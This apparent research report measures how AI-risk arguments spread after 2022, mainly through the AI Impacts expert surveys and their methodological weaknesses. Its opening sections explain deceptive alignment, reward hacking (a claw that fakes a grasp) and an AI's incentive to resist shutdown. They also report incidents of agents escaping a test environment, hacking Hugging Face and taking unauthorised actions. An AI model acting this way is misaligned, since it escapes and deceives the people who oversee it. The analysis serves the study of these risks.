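# Measuring changes in academic and policy uptake of AI-risk arguments after 2022

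## What uptake means, and the order of events since 2022

AI-risk arguments are the reasons people give for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 traces this worry to the early days of computer science, citing Alan Turing. The present debate about AI risk began on online forums in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the safety concern, at first expected advanced AI to be friendly. By September 2026, Bernie Sanders had asked the heads of AI companies to pause development because of catastrophic risk, and had then introduced a bill in the US Senate to ban superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules.

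Uptake is the spread of AI-risk arguments among AI researchers and policymakers. How far an argument has spread and what drove its spread are separate questions, and the answers to both depend on exactly what the argument claims.

### The argument in brief

Developers train modern AI systems partly by rewarding outputs that people approve of, and the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) build on this point in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They describe an experiment in which human raters rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the raters rewarded it. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In a toy game, an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys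 were scarce during training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

In a weak system a wrong goal is a nuisance. The danger comes from instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead": even a coffee-fetching machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Money and allies are useful for most goals too, and so is preventing anyone from rewriting the goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form, which Ngo and colleagues summarise. The power of a state *s* is the average value it offers across many possible reward functions *R*, roughly

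$$\text{Power}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,[V_R(s)],$$

where $V_R(s)$ is the reward an agent can still expect to collect from *s*. Turner's group proved that, in a wide class of environments, the best policy for a randomly chosen reward function tends to move towards high-power states. A state in which the agent is off offers little under most reward functions, so most optimal policies steer away from it. The theorem concerns idealised agents. Later work extends it to some imperfect ones, but whether a given neural network behaves like them is a further question.

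The last part of the argument gives a reason why testing might not catch such a system. A system that has its own long-term goals and recognises that it is in training does best by behaving well until its developers deploy it. Good behaviour earns their trust and keeps the training process from altering its goals. This is called deceptive alignment. If such systems then took over the work of building better AI, they could advance too quickly for people to supervise them. Ngo and colleagues offer much of this as conjecture about systems that do not yet exist. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further, writing that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would bring an unprecedented catastrophe.

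The optimists in the Los Angeles Times article mostly dispute the last step of the argument. They argue that even very capable AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, and that people usually fix problems as they emerge. Other critics dispute the first step because they regard AI as a tool without goals of its own. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that experts' beliefs cluster around two opposing views, AI as a tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

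### Five levels of uptake

The lowest level of uptake is having heard the argument, and even many specialists have not. In Field's sample of 111 AI experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract says 21% had heard of it, which does not fit the 63%.) The statement from the February 2025 Paris AI summit is roughly at this level. Thirteen days earlier, a report commissioned by 30 countries had described ways people could lose control of AI, but according to the House of Lords Library, the statement dealt mainly with inclusivity and sustainability.

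Mentioning an argument means repeating it in public, in any tone. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". This describes what other people believe and leaves his own view open. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, mentions the argument to reject it. He thinks talk of an AI takeover is overblown and told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

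Accepting the argument means treating the risk as real and serious. The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 expresses only this acceptance. Its single sentence, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no probability or date, so one signatory may have had a 1% chance in mind and another 50%.

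Some people do give a probability, which the field calls p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews, and that all three kept building at full speed. In July 2026 Amodei did join more than 1,000 tech employees in asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an Agence France-Presse report. The same year, though, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it stopped.

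Acting, the fifth level, can take opposite forms. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works there on aligning AI with human values, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but stayed at the company. Governments can also act only partially. The UK's AI Security Institute has research teams for both control and alignment, but in January 2026 the country had no AI-specific law.

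People do not always reach these levels in order. LeCun gives a probability, a p(doom) of 0%, without accepting the argument. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" but still wants governments to regulate. Several US banks have restricted what their own AI agents can reach. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) gives hacking and operational risk as the reasons and does not mention extinction. A new rule about AI is therefore weak evidence that the people who made it believe the argument.

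### What might have moved people

A translation effort is a paper, talk, book, statement or briefing that restates the arguments for people outside the community where they arose. Ngo and colleagues wrote theirs because most earlier versions used abstract concepts from classical AI, while the versions about deep learning were informal and barely engaged with its research literature, so machine-learning researchers had little to check the claims against. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* addressed a social obstacle. According to its preamble, people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can state without seeming eccentric. The statement makes the argument easier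 to repeat without adding new reasons to believe it.

A capability demonstration is a released or reported AI system that shows an audience what AI can now do. The standard example is ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot. Several demonstrations came in quick succession in 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of an "AGI era". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work at human level. The same month, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes that result as credible to many but not formally recognised. The mathematician in the title, Levent Alpöge, spent about six weeks working with Anthropic's model Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis,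 which had been open since 1859. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that two organisations reviewed his computer-checkable proof and were confident that it was correct.

Demonstrations like these make very capable AI seem near, but they bear on only that part of the argument. A proof in number theory is not evidence that the system that produced it has the wrong goals or would resist correction.

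Incidents, in which a deployed or tested AI system acts harmfully or outside its authorisation, do bear on that. The best known dates from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the actions an unintended by-product of the attempt to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This fits the middle of the argument, a harmful subgoal that nobody asked for, though it does not show that the agents had any lasting aim beyond the test. The same article says the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Because the count depends on reports, greater press interest alone could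 raise it.

Advocacy funding may also have played a part, since it pays for organisations that present the argument to legislators. One is ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligent AI and has the support of more than 100 UK parliamentarians. Its website, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the comparison to nuclear war that is central to the extinction statement.

The role of commercial interest is harder to judge because it would have to explain both why some industry leaders warn about AI and why others refuse to. On the day the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the suspicion that it was marketing. Sceptics in 2026 named more specific motives, such as regulation that would keep out new competitors or a higher valuation before a share listing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security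 researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that doomsday talk helps the companies recruit. But other industry leaders, some with ties to the White House, argue against slowing down at all, and Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement.

Media attention amplifies the effect of other events. Coxon was one employee announcing a resignation on X, but within weeks explainers on how AI might end humanity had reached readers in Los Angeles, Toronto and Dhaka.

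### The order of events

Several of the incidents below became public some time after they happened, so the dates are those of disclosure unless otherwise stated. Besides the accounts already named, International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* gives the sequence of the Hugging Face disclosures. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, covers the British government's tests, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, covers the wider investigation that followed. The dates of the November model releases come from the TecAdmin blog's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which took them from the developers.

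| Date | Kind | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Translation | Stuart Russell publishes the book *Human Compatible* |
| 2020 | Capability | OpenAI presents the language model GPT-3 |
| 2021–2023 | Translation | Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues publish papers on AI risk, including *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) |
| September 2022 | Translation | Ngo and colleagues restate the alignment problem for deep learning |
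| 30 November 2022 | Capability | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | Capability | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | Translation | Elon Musk and many others sign the pause letter, which asks for a halt in AI development |
| 30 May 2023 | Translation | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 29 January 2025 | Translation | First International AI Safety Report |
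| 18 December 2025 | Capability | The UK's AI Security Institute reports progress in some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control |
| 2026 | Translation | Second International AI Safety Report |
| 16–21 July 2026 | Incident | Hugging Face discloses a break-in of 11–13 July; five days later OpenAI discloses that its agents were involved |
| July–September 2026 | Incident | Anthropic discloses four cases in which models under test had internet access by mistake and affected outside systems |
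| 5 August 2026 | Incident | Stanciuc reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agents took unauthorised actions in UK government tests |
| 26 August 2026 | Incident | OpenAI publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in |
| 3 September 2026 | Capability | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Astra |
| September 2026 | Capability | OpenAI claims a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 26 September 2026 | Incident | Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are looking into tens of thousands of security incidents |
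| 9–18 November 2026 | Capability | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all release new flagship models |
| 21 November 2026 | Capability | Two organisations endorse the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude |

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Attribution means estimating how much of a change each cause produced. It is difficult here because new models and public warnings about AI risk arrived close together. The extinction statement came six months after ChatGPT and eleven weeks after GPT-4, which was released in the same month as the pause letter. A researcher who gave one opinion in the summer of 2022 and another in the autumn of 2023 had encountered both the models and the arguments in between, so comparing the two answers cannot separate their effects. It would help to study people who had encountered only one, such as those who read *Human Compatible* before ChatGPT existed,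 or to run an experiment that randomly assigns people to read the arguments.

The causes also influenced each other. Ngo and colleagues first published their paper before ChatGPT came out, then revised it to include tests on GPT-4. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own architecture and training, whereas an earlier attempt by other researchers to test models this way had been inconclusive. Someone who changes their mind after reading the revised paper has therefore seen both a translation effort and a capability demonstration. The sources also overlap. OpenAI released GPT-4 and employed Ngo when he wrote the paper, and its chief executive signed the extinction statement.

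Knowing the argument also affects how people interpret events. Russell described the Hugging Face break-in to an audience in Delhi as one of several "significant loss of control events". The banks that studied the same break-in concluded that they should protect their passwords better.

By late 2026 the exchange could take a single day. On a Sunday in November, Meta's chief AI officer warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* infers that his post was a response to the Riemann proof. The same day, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress. She gave the warnings as her reason, and the latest of them may have been a reaction to a demonstration.

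## What the large surveys of AI researchers show

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the main series that has asked AI researchers the same questions before and after ChatGPT, which is necessary to tell whether they changed their minds about AI risk. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 round took place that summer, before ChatGPT came out, and the next followed fourteen months later, in October 2023. The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. ESPAI therefore spans ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the extinction statement, but its latest answers predate the Hugging Face break-in by more than a year and a half.

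The series mostly measures the fourth level of uptake, the probability people assign to a catastrophe. A few questions also cover whether people accept the argument, or what society should do about it.

### How the survey works

AI Impacts selects researchers by where they publish, regardless of their views on AI risk. In 2022 it surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), expanded to six venues by adding ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. About 15% of those contacted took part. For the 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people invited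 by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent a subset of the survey questions, and often one of several wordings of the same question, to see how much the wording alone changes the answers. It has kept the questions almost the same from one round to the next, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

The best-known question is about timing. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines it, exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents consider only whether this is feasible, and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Half of them receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and name the number of years until HLMI is that likely. The other half receive three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and give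 a probability for each. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI arriving within *t* years. AI Impacts then averages the curves of all *N* respondents:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which this pooled average reaches 50%. Individual respondents may name very different years.

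The surveys cover catastrophe in two places. One is a long-run question, in which respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and consider how "positive or negative" its overall impact on humanity will be. They divide 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts has used this question since 2016.

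The extinction questions are more explicit. Each respondent sees one of several versions, all with the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, respondents give the probability that "future AI advances" will cause this. In the loss-of-control version, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third version, new in 2023, adds a 100-year limit to the general one. Respondents are not told to assume HLMI in any of these versions.

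### Results of the four rounds

The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2016 median comes from the paper on the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2016 figure for safety research comes from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which studied a similar group of researchers. The other figures up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

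| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Long-run question, extremely bad outcome: median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Same question: mean | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| Same question: share giving 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% | – |
| General extinction question: median | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Same question: mean | – | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
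| All extinction versions: share giving 10% or more | – | – | 41–51%, depending on version | 51% |
| Want safety research to have higher priority | 47% | slightly under 70% | 70% | 72% |

In 2023, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance when asked the long-run question. In 2024, 26% gave extinction or disempowerment at least that chance in response to the extinction questions. The extinction questions also drew higher answers than the long-run question in 2023, so the difference between these figures is not evidence that strong pessimism more than doubled.

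### Earlier dates, but the same median

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years closer, after moving by one year over the previous six. The shift does not depend on how AI Impacts framed the question. In 2023, respondents given fixed dates put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Both are shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

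The four additional venues do not explain the thirteen-year change either. Grace and colleagues report that the wider sample had no notable effect on opinion. They found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, so a larger share of them would bring the date forward. But even an increase of 20 percentage points in that share would account for only about two of the thirteen years.

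Forecasts for particular tasks barely moved by comparison. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers in 2023 expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average date came forward by one year.

Meanwhile, the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. At first sight this looks like a contradiction, since people who think that very powerful AI is much closer might be expected to worry more. But the two questions measure different things:

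$$P(\text{catastrophe by year } T)\approx P(\text{HLMI by } T)\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid \text{HLMI by } T)$$

The timing question measures the first factor on the right, and the long-run question comes close to measuring the second. A researcher can consistently move the forecast date for HLMI thirteen years earlier and leave the second factor at 5%, but should then expect more danger in the next few decades because the first factor has grown. An earlier date raises the second factor only for someone who thinks that safety work needs the time. Portfolio makes this point about the dates, but the median respondent in 2023 apparently did not apply it.

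The median can also stay the same for seven years while many of the answers around it change. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The middle answer was therefore between 5% and 10%, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median was exactly 5%. It would have been the same if the share answering at least 10% had been 30% or 45%.

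### Did worry fall in 2023?

The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome 10% or more does show movement, and it went down, from 48% of 559 people in 2022 to 38% of 2,704 people in 2023. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.52}{559}+\frac{0.38\times 0.62}{2704}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The fall of 10 points is more than four times as large, with a 95% interval of roughly 5.5 to 14.5 points. Chance in drawing the samples is not a plausible explanation. That leaves a real change of opinion or a change in who answered.

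The best check would be to compare only NeurIPS and ICML authors in both years. Without that comparison, one can still estimate how the newcomers would have had to answer for the original group to have stayed at 48%. If the two original venues supplied half of the 2023 sample, only about 28% of the other half could have given 10% or more. A 20-point gap between neighbouring venues would be hard to reconcile with Grace and colleagues' statement that the extra venues made no notable difference, although that statement is about the forecasts for tasks, not extinction.

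The surveys also differed in how many respondents answered the question. In 2022, 559 of 738 respondents (76%) answered it, compared with 97% in 2023. If AI Impacts left people out at random in 2022, the missing answers don't bias the result. But if some people gave up or skipped the question because it seemed far-fetched, the 48% is too high. In the extreme case, where all the missing people would have answered below 10%, the true share for 2022 was 36%, and the share did not fall between the two surveys.

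The extinction questions are a better test, because AI Impacts put two of the versions to separate random groups in both years. The answers hardly changed, though they should have fallen if researchers had really become less worried. The mean for the general version rose from 15.7% to 16.2% (0.5 points, standard error 1.9), and the mean for the loss-of-control version fell from 20.5% to 19.4% (1.1 points, standard error 2.3). Weighted by precision, the combined change is a fall of 0.2 points (standard error 1.5), compared with a fall of 5 points in the mean for the long-run question. The 2022 groups were small, at 149 and 162 people, but together they are large enough to make a 5-point fall in these answers unlikely.

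On the long-run question, the average probability of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, taken together, also fell slightly. This looks more like a shift away from both extremes than a turn towards optimism. The data do show a fall from 48% to 38%, but this is therefore weak evidence that researchers found AI-risk arguments less convincing after a year of hearing about them. It is even weaker evidence that many researchers were persuaded by those arguments in 2023.

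### The rise at the end of 2024

The fourth round is the first in which extinction estimates rose. The median answer to the general version of the question doubled from 5% to 10%, but a small shift in answers can produce that change. The median is likely to be 5% when slightly less than half of a group answers 10% or more, and it is 10% when slightly more than half does.

The shares suggest a modest increase. In 2024, 51% of respondents across all three versions gave at least 10%. In 2023, the share ranged from 41% to 51% depending on the version, and based on how many people answered each one, the combined share must have been between 44% and 49%. The increase was therefore between 2 and 7 points. The combined mean also rose, from a calculated 16.6% in 2023 to 18.2% in 2024. If the 2024 answers were as spread out as those of 2023, this difference is about twice its standard error.

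That is enough to take seriously, but a change in the sample could also explain it. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two rounds, so roughly a third of the people expected to reply did not. Suppose 46% of the full group, a figure in the middle of the 2023 range, would have given extinction at least a 10% chance. The share among those who did reply would rise to 51% if the share among those who dropped out were 36%. Nobody knows whether it was, but a mild tendency for unworried researchers to ignore the invitation would be enough to produce that difference.

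The date for HLMI came forward by another five years in the same round, to 2042.

### What researchers accept, and what they want

The headline probabilities do not show which steps of the AI-risk argument respondents accept, but other answers give some evidence. One step is the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and progress becomes more than ten times faster within a few years. AI Impacts asked about this in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and each time the median respondent rated the argument for an intelligence explosion about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after high-level machine intelligence. These answers did not visibly change after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

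On the part of the AI-risk argument about goals, respondents in 2023 read a summary of Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today. Respondents also estimated how likely some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Over 80% thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power, the part of the argument that leads to a takeover, was the only trait with a median estimate below an even chance.

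In the same survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. This seems odd, given that 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Perhaps many researchers think the popular version of the worry is confused but their own is sound. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extinction-level outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

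Support for safety research has grown a great deal since 2016, but nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the extinction statement. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2021, reported 68% in a survey of similar researchers. That survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions, so part of the difference might be due to wording. But AI Impacts, using its earlier definition, found almost 70% in the summer of 2022. The figure has risen by only 2 or 3 points since then.

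Not all of this support for safety research should be counted as uptake of AI-risk arguments, because respondents can want such research without thinking about extinction. AI Impacts lists research on existential risks as only one example of safety research, alongside making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification and policy research. In 2023 it added work on biased AI models to the list for some respondents, which made no significant difference to the answers.

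The researchers surveyed worried most about false information and manipulation of public opinion, and less about rogue AI. In 2024, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The top two figures were slightly higher in 2023, at 86% and 79%.

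Researchers were split almost evenly on the pace of AI development. In 2024, 34% would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progressed more slowly, about the same as a year earlier. But those who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9% of all respondents, while those who preferred faster progress fell from 38% to 34%. Some researchers who already had doubts about the pace seem to have hardened their view.

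### Criticisms and replies

Every version of the catastrophe questions mentions extinction, so the wording may prompt respondents to think of it. The evidence for this is fairly good. Portfolio describes another study, with more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The contrast suggests that ESPAI records what researchers say when asked about the subject, not how often they think of it, although someone can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about something else.

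In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace replies to critics that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey, and she partly blames her own team's terse account of the 2022 round. As a safeguard, the 2023 survey asked each respondent two of four different questions about extinction-like outcomes, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. This is a good answer to the criticism that the result depends on the wording of one question, but not to the criticism that the survey leads respondents, because all four questions share the feature that critics would object to.

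Answers to the different versions are also inconsistent. Loss of control is one of several ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the loss-of-control version drew a mean of 19.4% in 2023, compared with 16.2% for the general version, and the gap was similar in 2022. Naming a concrete mechanism apparently makes the outcome easier to imagine. The gap of about 3 points is larger than any change in the extinction answers from one round to the next. Tracking opinion therefore requires comparing answers to identical wordings, and a single figure such as "10%" is hard to interpret without the question.

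Framing effects can be much larger than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and fell sharply when people first saw examples of low-probability events. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' training may make them somewhat less susceptible to these effects. They also argue that better framing is less likely to sharply lower the researchers' estimates, because respondents who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher numbers. This is reasonable, but people who find the risk plausible are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

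The most obvious inconsistency in the AI Impacts surveys is between the dates forecast for HLMI and for the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, researchers gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving by 2116, some 70 years later than HLMI, although one would expect the two dates to be close because occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much. They suggest that respondents may have thought about physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have answered as if the question were about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

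This weakens the dates as forecasts more than as a measure of change. The date for full automation also moved earlier, by 48 years between 2022 and 2023 and by another 18 years in 2024, to 2098. On both questions, researchers came to expect very capable AI sooner.

The dates also depend on choices in the analysis. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024), by Tom Adamczewski, examines these choices. According to a LessWrong announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he improved on the original analysis of the 2023 data and released open code so that anyone can run their own. AI Impacts also revised its 2022 date for HLMI from 2059 to 2060 after minor changes to the code and data cleaning, though this correction is much smaller than the thirteen-year shift.

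Low response rates are the other standing objection. Grace and colleagues answer that 15% is normal for such a large survey of experts, since surveys that invite over 20,000 people tend to get rates of around 10%. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Such checks work for characteristics the organisers can observe, like career stage, but what matters here is interest in AI risk, which they cannot observe in people who never reply. A survey from an organisation devoted to the future of AI might well attract people who are worried about it. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such samples may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could make the forecast dates earlier.

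Researchers at leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. ESPAI mainly covers academic and publishing researchers, so it cannot show whether opinion inside OpenAI or Anthropic has moved differently.

Finally, AI researchers are not trained forecasters. In 2023 they expected that AI would take 27 years to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. The Riemann proof came three years later. A mathematician worked on it with Claude, so it was not quite the same feat, but 2050 already looks late. This is a serious criticism of the survey's predictions, but it hardly matters for measuring uptake, because the aim there is to learn what researchers believe, even if they are wrong.

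### Other surveys

Unlike ESPAI, one older study went back to the same individuals. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, including some who had taken part in the 2016 round of ESPAI. These repeat participants' 50% date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. That is a reason for caution about the thirteen-year shift after 2022, because this forecast moved fourteen years in the opposite direction while AI was advancing quickly. The 2022 and 2023 groups were larger, and the 2024 round has since confirmed the direction of the later shift for both HLMI and the automation of labour, but long-range dates evidently move a good deal for reasons that have little to do with events.

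Zhang and colleagues' median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with ESPAI's 5%. The difference should not be read as a dip in 2019, because they used a slightly different definition, human-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. Respondents may see such a system as less dangerous than one that outperforms everyone at everything. Together, the two results put the typical researcher's estimate before ChatGPT in the low single digits, and almost certainly above zero.

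The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the most promising instrument for measuring changes from now on. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The published results begin in 2025, so the panel has no baseline from before ChatGPT and cannot measure the changes of 2023. It could still detect the effects of the incidents of 2026. In late spring of that year, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This was a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. If the institute asks the same people again, it will have the before-and-after comparison that ESPAI lacks for that event.

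The panel's experts also still disagree widely. A quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The median expert expects less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and the public expects less progress than the experts do on 71% of the questions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. It had 272 participants, some from institutions that specialise in AI risk, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that they estimated a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. The number matches ESPAI's 10%, but the study defined catastrophe as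 more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without threatening human survival. NDTV presents the estimate as part of growing concern among experts, but a single estimate from a different group cannot show that concern has grown.

The weakest evidence comes from small polls taken during the excitement of autumn 2026. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, just over four in ten put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Even if Cybernews chose the researchers at random, the margin of error for so small a sample is nearly 10 points either way. The figure is no higher than the shares that ESPAI found for extinction in 2023, well before the incidents of 2026.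 Nearly 38% of the Cybernews respondents named malicious use by humans as the main danger of the next ten years, ahead of AI that pursues its own goals.

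## Counting existential-risk language in research papers and policy texts

ESPAI prompts its respondents to consider extinction, but nobody prompts researchers writing conference papers or speakers in the House of Lords to mention it, so their words are better evidence of what they choose to bring up. Counting those words measures the second level of uptake, mentioning an argument, but not acceptance, because a sentence that calls AI extinction nonsense can contain the same terms as one that warns of it.

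The main difficulty is that people wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT's release. Almost every AI-related phrase became more common, including phrases that fell as a share of all writing about AI.

### How a count works

The researcher first chooses a corpus, the collection of texts to search, which determines whose uptake the count measures. The rule for including a text has to stay the same throughout, or a change in the corpus will look like a change in opinion.

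The next step is to choose how to identify mentions. A list of search terms, such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", is easy for others to check and repeat, but it misses texts that express the idea in different words. The alternative is a classifier, a program that uses labelled examples or written instructions to sort texts by meaning. It can detect paraphrases, but its mistakes are harder to trace.

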